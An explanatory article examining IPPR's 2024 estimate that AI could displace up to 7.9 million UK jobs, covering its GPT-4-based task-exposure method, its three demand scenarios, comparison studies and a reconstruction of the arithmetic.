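# IPPR's estimate that AI puts up to 8 million UK jobs at risk

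## The estimate and the ideas behind it

On 27 March 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank in London, estimated that artificial intelligence could displace up to 8 million jobs in the United Kingdom. The exact number was 7.9 million, from the worst of three scenarios. In the central scenario 4.4 million jobs are lost, and in the best scenario none are. All three scenarios assume that firms have connected generative AI, software that produces text, code and data on request, to their own databases and systems. For the AI already on sale in early 2024, IPPR's worst case was 1.5 million jobs lost. IPPR published these numbers in a press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), whose full headline includes the words "unless government acts".

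IPPR's press release is based on *Transformed by AI* (2024), a report by its economist Carsten Jung and research fellow Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan. *Transformed by AI* describes the scenarios as tools for thinking and "not predictions", and calls the worst one "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes". In that scenario, firms use AI only to cut staff, output does not grow, and nobody who loses a job finds another. IPPR was less guarded in the press release, where it called the worst case "a real possibility" if government does not intervene and companies do as they like. It gave no probability or date for any of the scenarios. The closest it came to a date was Jung's remark in the release that AI could transform knowledge work over the next five years, which is a much less specific claim than 7.9 million lost jobs.

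IPPR (2026) repeated the figure on 29 May 2026 while publicising a new report on workers' rights. It said AI "could eventually" displace up to eight million UK jobs, but this time it left out the central and best cases.

IPPR is a registered charity that calls itself "the progressive policy think tank". It is close to the Labour government. In the 2026 release, IPPR promotes itself by listing former staff in Downing Street, the cabinet and parliament, and takes credit for ideas behind several government policies, including the National Wealth Fund and the energy company GB Energy. There is also evidence of the connection outside the release. In December 2026, IPPR's journal printed a lecture by the Labour MP Darren Jones on AI, climate change and defence (Jones, 2026, in *A modern Britain*). These ties don't make the estimate wrong, but it helps to know that IPPR published it with a policy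 programme. The gap between 7.9 million and zero is the argument for that programme, because if the outcome depends that heavily on choices, those choices are worth a government's attention.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A new technology takes over or speeds up some of those tasks, and the job changes once the employer has decided what to do with the time saved. IPPR took this approach, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rate whether a person could do each of about 22,000 tasks at least 50 per cent faster with AI.

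A hypothetical office can illustrate the four terms that follow from this. Four personal assistants together support twelve managers. Typing up minutes, answering routine emails and booking travel make up half of their tasks and take up half of their week. They spend the rest of it greeting visitors, settling quarrels and finding missing equipment.

*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that a person could do at least 50 per cent faster with AI. If AI speeds up the minutes, emails and bookings by that much, but no other tasks, the assistants' job has 50 per cent exposure. *Automation* is stricter, because the machine does the task with no person involved. If an assistant has AI draft the minutes and then corrects them, the task is exposed but not automated. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan say their exposure figures would have been much lower if they had counted only full automation.

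Now suppose AI halves the time that the exposed tasks take, which frees a quarter of each assistant's week. Each assistant can then look after four managers instead of three. The employer could keep all four assistants and have them look after sixteen managers, which is *augmentation* because the same people produce more. Or it could stay with twelve managers and keep three assistants, which is *displacement* because fewer people produce the same amount. The software, the exposure and the productivity gain are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether four more managers want an assistant.

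Estimating job losses from a count of exposed tasks requires an assumption about demand, and IPPR makes a different one in each of its three scenarios. As an example of limited demand, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that a marketing copywriter might produce 30 per cent more text with AI, but there may be only so much marketing copy that anyone wants to buy.

IPPR did not always distinguish between AI speeding up a person's work and AI automating it. It tested whether AI speeds up the work, but in the press release it wrote of "AI doing 59 per cent of tasks", which sounds much more like automation.

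### The 47 per cent figure of 2013

In a famous study that preceded IPPR's, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that computers put about 47 per cent of total US employment at risk. They looked at whole occupations, whereas IPPR later looked at tasks. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they went through 70 occupations in O*NET, the US government-sponsored database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They marked an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of it, and 0 if not. Then they took nine O*NET ratings for things that machines of the time did badly, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a statistical model to predict the marks from those ratings. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Those above 0.7 counted as high risk,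 and they employed 47 per cent of American workers, or roughly 65 million people.

Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the marks and having it predict the other half. It scored about 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that the marks were consistent with one another, but no evidence that they were correct. As Frey and Osborne acknowledged, nobody can tell whether an occupation is computerisable until someone has computerised it.

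*The Future of Employment* gave a timescale of "perhaps a decade or two", but its section on limitations states, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Its model left out cheap labour, regulation and public resistance, each of which could slow automation. Few readers remembered that the paper did not estimate actual job losses. In *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT*, Benanav (2023) summarised it as claiming that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear within one to two decades, and blamed it for a flood of hype about robots. Even this critic of the hype mistook an estimate of what machines might be able to do for a forecast of what employers would do. Readers could easily misread the phrase "8 million jobs at risk" in the same way.

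Generative AI then undermined what had looked like the safest prediction in the 2013 paper, that journalists, software engineers and art directors were at low risk because their jobs call for creativity and social skill. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) accepted that language models could now handle many on-screen social exchanges, along with creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still did not expect widespread displacement, because somebody had to write the prompt and repair the result, and the models made things up too often for a firm to trust them with its best customers. They compared the situation to Uber's arrival. With satellite navigation, drivers no longer needed to know every street in New York. More people became drivers, and drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent in cities that Uber entered, but the driving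 jobs did not vanish. Part of their argument rested on a guess that language models could not get much better because fresh data and money were lacking, which later models showed to be wrong.

In the same essay, Frey and Osborne conclude that estimates built on the fraction of tasks a machine can do will be flawed, an objection that applies directly to IPPR. Their example is the lamplighter. Electric street lamps, each with its own switch, made the job so easy that children could do it on the way to school. Then engineers began to control whole streets from substations, and lamplighters were no longer needed. None of this required a robot that could carry a ladder, so a researcher who had scored the lamplighter's tasks one at a time would have found a fairly safe job.

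This seems right, so a task count can be too low as well as too high. IPPR partly allowed for the problem. It described a later phase in which firms rebuild their processes around AI, and it excluded from its count the tasks that AI could speed up only after such a reorganisation. The 7.9 million is therefore the worst case for one stage of the technology, and AI's total effect on employment could be larger.

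### Sceptics and warners in early 2024

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan divide those debating AI at the time into "sceptics", who expected limited disruption in the coming years, and "warners", who expected serious disruption within a decade or so.

Earlier predictions of mass job losses had not come true, which favoured the sceptics. On 19 January 2024, in *Britain isn't post-work*, Bell and Slaughter (2024) were annoyed by a BBC headline about International Monetary Fund research, which said AI would "hit 40% of jobs". They wrote that so many books and columns had promised robots would destroy all the jobs that it was hard to see how any could be left. Torsten Bell was then chief executive of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that works on living standards. He became Labour's candidate in Swansea West that May, as Eaton recounts in *Torsten Bell*, so the dispute was evidently not between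 left and right.

Bell backed his sarcasm with data. In Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's summary of his case, 14 years of predictions of mass unemployment had failed, many people, especially high earners, were working longer hours than before, employers had plenty of unfilled vacancies, and women had been entering paid work for decades. The two IPPR researchers "strongly agree" with all this. Their reservation concerns pay, since a technology can make some jobs much worse paid without changing the number of jobs. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attribute between 50 and 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to automation.

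In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, David Autor (2024), a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the sceptics a theory. Autor first argues that birth rates have fallen so far that rich countries will run out of workers before they run out of jobs, unless immigration changes massively. Everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 is already alive. Autor also argues that AI is a tool, "like a calculator or a chainsaw", and that tools mostly help people with expertise do more. Autor's model is the American nurse practitioner, a nurse with an extra master's degree who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, which only doctors used to do. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022. AI did not cause that growth, but Autor thinks AI could help many more people without elite training move up in a similar way. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan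 add a finding from Autor's earlier work with colleagues, that around 60 per cent of today's US jobs did not exist in 1940.

Autor argues that AI does the opposite of what earlier computers did, which fits poorly with their view that Autor is saying this time will not be different. Earlier computers followed explicit rules, eliminated a layer of clerical and production work, and made the judgement of doctors and lawyers more valuable. AI learns know-how that nobody can write down as rules, so it could spread that judgement more widely. Autor also grants that AI will automate some existing work, and describes the thesis as "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". The demographic argument may well be correct about the total number of jobs, but it does not show whether a 55-year-old secretary would get one of them, or at what wage.

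Among the warners, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan lean on Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, puts the disagreement in a form that I find hard to improve on, so to speak

Since the Industrial Revolution, people have moved to harder work as machines have taken over easier work. They can keep doing so if there is no upper limit to the complexity of the tasks a human brain can perform. If there is a limit, machines may reach it, and then no harder work would remain for people to move to.

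Korinek draws three scenarios from this. One is business as usual. In the other two, AI becomes able to do any intellectual task a person can do (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), after 20 years in one and five in the other. Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10 per cent. In the economic model behind them, wages rise at first in all three. They then collapse in the two AGI scenarios as the economy gets close to AGI, while output grows faster than ever. A healthy labour market in the early years therefore does little to show which scenario is under way, which is a problem for the sceptics. Korinek advises governments to prepare for all three scenarios, including business as usual.

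IPPR took a position between the warners and the sceptics. Like the warners, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan think generative AI is a major change, because it already produces work that often passes for human work, and because most office work is digital and needs little new investment before AI can help with it. They expect fast adoption, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while steam engines took about 120 years to spread and electricity about 60. This comparison favours AI, since opening a free account is a much smaller step than reorganising a payroll department. Like the sceptics, they expect no immediate "job apocalypse". They expect firms to experiment first and then adopt the easy uses, which would have a small effect overall but a large one in some office occupations. AI could transform large numbers of jobs only if firms integrated it more deeply.

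They do not, however, share the sceptics' view that history is reassuring. Earlier waves of automation took decades, so few people had to change occupation mid-career, and children went into different work from their parents. Workers who must move quickly need skills that overlap with the jobs on offer, and often lack them. Some earlier disruptions also lasted a very long time. When textile work moved from British homes into factories from the late 18th century, many women lost their livelihood, and women's share of employment did not return to its earlier peak until the 1980s.

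## March 2024: how IPPR measured which tasks AI could speed up

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan gave GPT-4 written descriptions of tasks and asked it which ones AI could speed up. Nobody at IPPR timed people working with and without AI. According to GPT-4's answers, AI could speed up 11 per cent of tasks straight away and 59 per cent once firms had connected it to their own systems. All the job scenarios are based on those two figures.

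### From task lists to hours of work

The descriptions came from O*NET, which breaks each American occupation into tasks of about a sentence each. To apply them to Britain, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan matched O*NET's occupations to those in the Labour Force Survey (LFS), the household survey that the Office for National Statistics uses to estimate UK employment. Four other researchers had shared the crosswalk they used, a table that pairs job titles in one classification with those in another. The result was a list of about 22,000 tasks.

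For every task, IPPR then gave GPT-4 the task and the occupation, and asked whether a person could do the task at least 50 per cent faster using GPT-4 or a similar model. IPPR also told GPT-4 what such models can do, including writing text, analysing data and using plug-ins (add-on programs). GPT-4 answered yes or no. IPPR uses the term *here-and-now AI* for this kind of AI as it stood in early 2024, used without changes to how people organise their work.

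"50 per cent faster" is ambiguous. Strictly, somebody who becomes 50 per cent faster at an hour-long task needs 40 minutes, but many people would take the phrase to mean half the time, or 30 minutes. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the study that IPPR's method follows, used a clearer test: whether AI could cut the time by at least half without making the result worse. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan left quality out of their question and do not say which reading of "faster" they meant. More tasks would pass on the 40-minute reading, and nobody can tell which reading GPT-4 applied.

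An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that received a yes answer. For the economy as a whole, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan scaled the results by hours worked, so larger occupations count for more. The LFS records how long people work, but not how they divide their time between tasks. The two researchers call their measure "weighted" but do not give the weights for tasks within an occupation, which can affect its exposure. When Eloundou and colleagues ignored how important each task was to a job, barbers had fairly high exposure, presumably because paperwork counted as much as cutting hair.

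### The instructions for integrated AI

IPPR uses *integrated AI* to mean generative AI that firms have connected to their data and software, and that can make bookings, place orders and carry out similar steps itself. Only some early versions existed in March 2024, so IPPR was asking GPT-4 to assess a partly hypothetical system. In a second prompt, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan described it as AI at GPT-4's level that could use the internet, run code, analyse images and video, and access specialist data and other software. Both headline figures therefore assume a model no cleverer than GPT-4, and the whole rise from 11 to 59 per cent comes from connecting it to data and tools.

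Under the second prompt, GPT-4 also had to answer no if a task involved exercising authority, usually needed a lot of empathy or carried high stakes. The same applied if a firm would first need to re-engineer the work, for example by installing cameras or starting to record information.

These instructions rule out some tasks that AI might well speed up, such as the paperwork for a high-stakes decision, because people might not want AI involved. The 59 per cent is therefore not a technical ceiling, and a prompt without these rules would presumably have produced a higher figure. The prompt also told GPT-4 not to explain its answers, so there is no reasoning to inspect when an answer looks odd.

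### What came out

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan sorted the tasks into five types and charted the exposure of each.

| Type of task | Exposed to here-and-now AI | Exposed to integrated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive cognitive and analytical | 19% | 70% |
| Organisational and strategic | 13% | 78% |
| Non-repetitive cognitive and analytical | 8% | 72% |
| Interpersonal and communication | 5% | 40% |
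| Manual, operational and technical | 0% | 10% |

The exposure of non-routine cognitive work rises from 8 to 72 per cent. This is the most unusual result in the table, because older automation mostly affected routine work. But the boundary between routine and non-routine work is loose. In its press release, IPPR gives database management as an example of routine cognitive work, and creating and maintaining databases as an example of non-routine cognitive work.

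The chart's figures do not quite match the headline figures. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that interpersonal tasks take up about 32 per cent of hours worked, and manual and social tasks together about half. If all the remaining hours went on organisational tasks, the type most exposed to integrated AI, overall exposure would be about 54 per cent, and any realistic mix would give less. The 11 per cent figure is only just reachable, and only if all the remaining hours went on repetitive cognitive tasks.

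The gap may exist because the chart counts every task within a type equally, while the headline figures count hours. If the tasks that take up most working time are more exposed than the rare ones, the headline figure would be higher. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan do not discuss the gap. It is small next to the other uncertainties below, but it means nobody can reproduce the 59 per cent from the published chart.

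### Four tasks from the appendix

The report's appendix shows how Jung and Srinivasa Desikan judged individual tasks. For example, they scored a marketing director's task of analysing sales trends to forecast future conditions as "yes" for both kinds of AI, because existing tools could already speed up data analysis a great deal.

One of the tasks assessed was a secondary school teacher preparing reports on students for the school's administration. It was rated as a task that here-and-now AI couldn't speed up, because the teacher would have to do a lot of administration and checking, but that integrated AI could, because it could get the information from the school's databases. The first rating is debatable, since a teacher with a page of notes on each child could have pasted them into ChatGPT in 2024 and asked for a draft.

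A human resources officer monitors whether a company and its staff keep to labour agreements. GPT-4 again answered no for here-and-now AI and yes for integrated AI, because a system could compare the agreements with reports of infringements, which employees might send in through an app. But if the company has no such app, somebody has to start recording information, which the prompt gives as a reason to answer no. The same problem affects an example in the main text, where AI orders a restaurant's supplies once the staff log their stocks in an app. The line between a useful connection to existing systems and re-engineering is hard to draw, and a large part of the 59 per cent may depend on where GPT-4 drew it.

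Leading a university classroom discussion got two noes. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that AI could conceivably do it in a virtual classroom, but only if universities redesigned teaching. Installing window frames also got two noes, because a chatbot can't do physical work. So a no can mean either that AI is unable to help or that it could help only if people changed how they expect things to work.

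### The checks against IPPR's own scoring

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan scored a sample of tasks themselves and compared their scores with GPT-4's. The two sets of scores matched on 87 per cent of tasks for here-and-now AI and 76 per cent for integrated AI. In the appendix, they also report a sample of 250 tasks with a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Most disagreements were over borderline work such as research, analysis and monitoring.

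The 87 per cent agreement is probably a weaker result than the 76 per cent for integrated AI. If only 11 per cent of tasks deserve a yes, a rater who answered no to everything would agree with a careful rater about 89 per cent of the time, assuming the sample had roughly the same share of yes answers as the full list. For integrated AI the answers are more evenly split, and two raters who each said yes to a random 59 per cent of tasks would agree only about 52 per cent of the time. Agreement on 76 per cent is clearly better than that, though it still means disagreement on about one task in four.

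The correlation of 0.8 is harder to interpret. It appears in the appendix just after the integrated-AI prompt, but when two raters give yes-or-no answers and agree on 76 per cent of them, the correlation cannot be higher than about 0.6, so the two figures must come from different samples, different versions of the prompt or different ways of scoring. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan do not say which.

IPPR also adjusted the prompts to bring GPT-4's answers closer to its own judgements, and it does not mention keeping a separate set of tasks for the final test. The agreement between GPT-4's answers and IPPR's judgements therefore shows that GPT-4 could apply IPPR's rules roughly as IPPR would, but it is not evidence that workers save time.

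Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite an experiment that measured how long tasks took. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 finished tasks 25 per cent faster and produced better work. This was a real gain for highly paid people doing difficult work, but it was half of what IPPR's test requires. The result covers one profession, so it does not refute the 11 per cent figure, but it suggests that a 50 per cent gain is a lot to assume from a task description.

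### Eloundou and colleagues' study

Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, did a fuller version of the same exercise for the United States in 2023. They had people and an early version of GPT-4 sort O*NET's tasks into three groups: those with no exposure, those that a model like ChatGPT could speed up on its own, and those that would also need software built on top of the model. IPPR's "here-and-now AI" roughly matches the model on its own, and its "integrated AI" matches the model with extra software.

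People judged that a model alone could halve the time for 15 per cent of tasks, and GPT-4's estimate was 14 per cent. With extra software, the figures rose to 47 per cent for people and 56 per cent for GPT-4. IPPR's figures of 11 and 59 per cent are close to GPT-4's. This is reassuring about IPPR's arithmetic, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both studies asked versions of the same model much the same question about the same database.

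The study also shows that high raw agreement can hide large differences in judgement. People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8 per cent of tasks when judging whether a model alone could halve the time a task takes, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.22. They agreed mostly because nearly all their answers were no, and their few yes answers were often for different tasks. When extra software also counted, agreement was similar, at 82.1 per cent, but the correlation rose to 0.65.

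Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their method. Their raters knew language models well but not the occupations they were judging. GPT-4's answers changed with the wording and order of the prompt. They called the 50 per cent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and guessed that real time savings would be lower than their estimates. They also wrote that the analysis would be largely invalid if jobs do not really break down into tasks. They treated the human ratings as their main results, whereas IPPR used people only for the spot checks.

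### GPT-4 as a judge of GPT-4

A language model may overrate language models, because it was trained on years of optimistic writing about AI and can't draw on first-hand experience of office work. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did give higher ratings than people when extra software counted, but the difference was a modest 9 percentage points.

The best British evidence comes from Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*. In the 2026 version of their paper, nine models from three companies rate the same tasks under the same instructions. The models ranked work similarly from less to more exposed, with correlations between any two models' rankings of 0.74 to 0.92. But their estimates of how much work is exposed differed widely, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model.

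That range exaggerates the differences between models, because many jobs score near 0.5 and a small shift moves them across the threshold. The average score, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, is a fairer comparison with IPPR's figures. Choosing a different model could therefore raise or lower an estimate like IPPR's by a large fraction, even if nothing in the world had changed. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three models and 894 American occupations. The choice of model changed the level of exposure but not its broad relationship with older measures.

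The newer of the nine models did not consistently give higher scores, and Google's latest gave the lowest average of the nine. Averaging the scores of several models cannot remove an error that they share, as Henseke and colleagues point out, and models trained on much the same text may share quite a few errors.

A model's labels also vary at random. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output, and more than 20 per cent of the labels changed. This matters less for a total over 22,000 tasks, where random errors in both directions partly cancel, than for a single task or a small occupation.

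To address this, they gave models news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do, along with facts about each workplace, before asking for a rating. Human and AI judges preferred the resulting rating in over 72 per cent of the cases where it differed from an unaided one. The new ratings were also closer to people's actual use of AI. This supports the criticism that unaided ratings are too high, although AI can be capable of a task for years before people use it for that task, so a rating that exceeds current use isn't necessarily wrong.

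A later paper by the same three researchers, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), weakens the case for the remedy. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi found that the added context mainly lowered the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. With the same seven models, the average score fell from 0.465 to 0.311 when the context was added.

IPPR's claim that office work is more exposed than manual work would probably hold if a different judge rated the tasks. The 59 per cent figure would probably change, because it is a level rather than a comparison.

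### American tasks and British jobs

O*NET describes American work. A medical secretary in Ohio may spend much of the day on insurance claims, which a secretary in an NHS hospital rarely sees, and matching American job titles to British ones cannot correct for that. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticises Eloundou and colleagues' ratings more broadly because they apply to the language models of early 2023 and an American list of occupations. Researchers have used the scores for other countries and later years, and have not always repeated the original paper's warnings.

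Henseke and colleagues used the British Skills and Employment Surveys instead of O*NET. In these surveys, workers rate how important each of up to 44 activities is to their own job. The resulting ranking of occupations still correlates at 0.75 to 0.80 with existing measures of exposure to generative AI, including Eloundou and colleagues' American measure. They then repeated the method on an international survey with different questions, and the two rankings correlated at 0.94 across broad groups of occupations and industries.

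So the American lists are probably good enough to show which British jobs are more exposed than others. The British survey is an imperfect check, because its activities are general, such as problem-solving, and cover only about a third of working hours. It also cannot confirm the overall level of exposure, since the average was higher in the international survey than in the British one.

### What a yes or no leaves out

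GPT-4 answered only yes or no, so a task that AI makes 50 per cent faster got the same answer as one it finishes in seconds, and a task with a gain of 45 per cent got the same answer as one with no possible gain. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan noted that the size of the improvement was often uncertain, even where AI could clearly help.

Henseke and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters. When AI had to save 25 per cent of the time on a task for it to count, 29 per cent of British jobs scored above 0.5. When the threshold was 50 per cent, only 4 per cent of jobs did, though the ranking barely changed. In most of their ratings, the models spread probabilities over several levels of exposure instead of choosing one. When Henseke and colleagues used Eloundou and colleagues' original instructions, which require a single category, average exposure rose to 0.54, higher than the figure for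 any of the nine models.

A bigger choice is how much to count tasks that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated GPT-4's 2023 ratings with different weights for these tasks. If the tasks count for nothing, 5.5 million American workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The number rises to 36.2 million if they count half and 74.1 million if they count fully. The researchers argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice is about how much unrealised potential should count today.

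IPPR deserves some credit for publishing both ends of its range, from 11 per cent of tasks assuming no integration to 59 per cent assuming full integration. But the figure of 7.9 million jobs is based on the high end.

When the seven newer models in the same paper rated the tasks with the added context, they put between 12 and 24 per cent of tasks in the categories that need extra software or image analysis, compared with 41.4 per cent for GPT-4. Six of the seven also rated more tasks than GPT-4 did as ones AI could speed up on its own. The instructions partly explain both changes. They told the models to judge each task by the part that takes up most of the time. They also described an AI system of 2026, which can already browse the web and use office programs, so some of what IPPR called integration was by then an ordinary feature.

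### Ratings against actual use

The most direct test of a rating is whether people use AI for the tasks it marks as exposed. Henseke and colleagues had British survey answers from around the time IPPR was writing. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the share of workers using AI software rose from 31 to 47 per cent in the most exposed fifth of jobs, after adjusting for age, education and similar differences. The share in the least exposed fifth showed no clear change, going from 9 to 7 per cent. The exposure score ranks a random AI user above a random non-user about 72 per cent of the time.

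About a third of the link between exposure and AI use disappeared once Henseke and colleagues allowed for the other digital tools people used, so part of the link reflects computer work. Still, exposure did not predict the use of automated machinery, which is what one would hope for in a measure of exposure to language models.

Anthropic's usage data show a similar pattern. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who work for the company, compared use of its model, Claude, with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Tasks rated as ones a language model could speed up on its own accounted for 68 per cent of Claude use, and tasks rated as having no exposure for just 3 per cent, so the "no exposure" ratings fit actual use well.

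GPT-4's ratings predict use less well among the tasks it rated as at least partly exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory treated a task as in use if it had at least 100 observations, and only 7.6 per cent of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to their data had any counted use. In comparisons between an exposed task with counted use and one without, GPT-4 rated the used task higher only about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. For the newer models, the figure was 64 to 67 per cent. These results are compatible with the 68 per cent above because that figure counts conversations, so a few very popular tasks can dominate it, while Mouchel and colleagues counted each task once.

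For whole occupations, GPT-4's ratings correlate at 0.64 with Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of Claude use. This correlation is only limited support for the ratings, because the measure counts use only for tasks that GPT-4 had already rated as at least partly exposed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) likewise objects that such hybrid scores cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption because they include theoretical exposure.

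Low use of Claude does not prove that a rating was wrong, either. The people on one platform are not a cross-section of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) examines this problem by comparing the occupations of people using several AI services with those of American workers. A lawyer may use specialist legal software that never appears in Anthropic's records. And people often use AI for a small part of a task, such as drafting a note, without coming near IPPR's 50 per cent.

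### Faster work and fewer workers

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan accept that even a perfect exposure score would measure only how much AI could speed up tasks, not whether it would replace workers. Whether faster work leads to job losses depends on demand, as with the four personal assistants.

The test may be closer to measuring replacement than it sounds, though. When Eloundou and colleagues labelled tasks themselves, they found that halving the time corresponded closely to AI doing the core of the task or nearly all of it. But each task is only one of many in a job, and somebody still has to ask for the work and check it.

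IPPR's publicity has continued to blur the distinction. In *Revealed*, a later press release that cites an analysis of 22,000 tasks, IPPR says that up to 70 per cent of tasks in computer-based jobs "could be significantly transformed or replaced by AI".

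## March 2024: how exposed tasks became 7.9 million jobs

To estimate job losses from exposed tasks, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had to assume what employers would do with the time AI saves. They tried three assumptions for each of the two kinds of AI, which gave six results.

| Scenario | Here-and-now AI: jobs lost | Here-and-now AI: GDP gain | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: GDP gain |
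|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full augmentation | None | £92bn (4%) | None | £305bn (13.4%) |
| Central | 545,000 | £64bn (3.1%) | 4.4 million | £144bn (6.3%) |
| Full displacement | 1.5 million | None | 7.9 million | None |

All six results assume that firms use AI wherever they can, that workers do every exposed task exactly 50 per cent faster, and that every other task takes as long as before. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan use wages to value the extra output, so an hour saved for a barrister adds more to GDP than an hour saved for a typist. They don't subtract the cost of the software or of connecting it to a firm's systems.

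The scenarios differ in what they assume about demand. Under full augmentation, customers buy everything that the faster workers can produce, so everyone keeps their job. Under full displacement, customers buy only as much as before, and workers who are no longer needed find no other work. The central scenario assumes that occupations with exposure above 40 per cent lose staff because demand for their work stays fixed, and that demand grows enough in the rest to keep everyone employed.

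In the worst case, the UK would lose 7.9 million jobs, putting 24 per cent of workers out of work. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, counted 32.995 million people in work and 1.329 million unemployed in January to March 2023, the quarter of survey data that IPPR used. If everyone who lost a job looked for a new one and found none, unemployment would rise from 3.9 per cent to about 27 per cent. Total output would be unchanged, so the country as a whole would be no poorer. The income would move from the people who lost their jobs to the remaining staff and the firms' owners, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan accept that the owners might get all of it.

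### A reconstruction of the 7.9 million

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan don't give a formula, but they describe their assumptions in enough detail to attempt one. The calculation below is a reconstruction, not IPPR's own.

Let e be a job's exposure, written as a fraction. On IPPR's assumptions, output per worker then rises from 1 to about 1 + 0.5e. A firm whose customers want no more than before then needs only this share of its staff:

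1 / (1 + 0.5e)

For integrated AI, e is 0.59 on average. Output per worker rises to 1.295 times its original level, so firms can produce the same output with 77.2 per cent of their staff and do without the other 22.8 per cent. That share of the 33 million people in work is about 7.5 million jobs, close to IPPR's 7.9 million.

The remaining difference may come from how IPPR weighted its averages. The 59 per cent figure weights occupations by hours, whereas a count of jobs gives part-time and full-time workers the same weight. An average exposure of 63 per cent, weighted by person, would produce 7.9 million. Calculating losses separately for each occupation would lower the total slightly, because each additional increase in exposure removes fewer jobs than the one before. For example, doubling exposure from 50 to 100 per cent raises the loss from 20 to only 33 per cent of staff.

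Two of IPPR's other numbers fit the formula. Personal assistants and other secretaries have 69 per cent exposure to here-and-now AI, which implies a productivity gain of 34.5 per cent, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan give 35 per cent for secretarial occupations as a whole. That match could be a coincidence, since the wider secretarial group includes less exposed jobs. If the £305 billion gain is 29.5 per cent of all pay, total pay is about £1,030 billion, or £31,000 per person in work, which is a believable average for 2023.

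The £92 billion GDP gain from here-and-now AI is inconsistent with the other estimates. Here-and-now AI affects 19 per cent as many tasks as integrated AI and, in the worst case, eliminates 19 per cent as many jobs, but its GDP gain is 30 per cent as large. The gain should be less than 19 per cent of integrated AI's, because Jung and Srinivasa Desikan found that here-and-now AI mostly affects people on low and medium pay, whose time is worth less when valued at their wages. They do not explain the discrepancy, and I trust the job figures more than the GDP figures.

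The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that people keep dividing their day between tasks as before, so a personal assistant would type up 50 per cent more meeting minutes but greet no more visitors. A firm that wants the same mix of work would instead add up the time saved. The saving on exposed tasks is a third if "50 per cent faster" means that an hour's task takes 40 minutes, and half if it means 30 minutes.

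| Method | Here-and-now AI (e = 0.11) | Integrated AI (e = 0.59) |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker rises to 1 + 0.5e | 1.7 million | 7.5 million |
| An hour's task takes 40 minutes | 1.2 million | 6.5 million |
| An hour's task takes 30 minutes | 1.8 million | 9.7 million |
| IPPR's published worst case | 1.5 million | 7.9 million |

The two readings of that phrase therefore give estimates that differ by about 3 million jobs. The example of the four personal assistants used the 30-minute reading, under which three could do the work of four. The employer would still need three and a third under the 40-minute reading.

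Most measured productivity gains are smaller than 50 per cent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of roughly 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in experiments at real workplaces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, gives the same ranges. Using 15 to 30 per cent instead of 50 in the formula gives a loss of 2.7 to 5 million jobs. However, these experiments do not set a limit on what AI can do. Most of them used GPT-based models, and over 70 per cent of the experimental studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed looked at simple, well-defined tasks.

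The formula also caps losses at one job in three, which makes "worst case" a slightly misleading name. If AI sped up every task in a job, the firm would still need 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of the people doing it. Even if software could do the whole job unaided, IPPR's assumptions would still count only one job in three as lost.

### The 40 per cent line

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that they focus mostly on the central scenario, which depends on the 40 per cent exposure threshold. They give no reason for choosing that threshold. Under the reconstructed formula, an occupation with 41 per cent exposure loses 17 per cent of its staff, while one with 39 per cent loses none.

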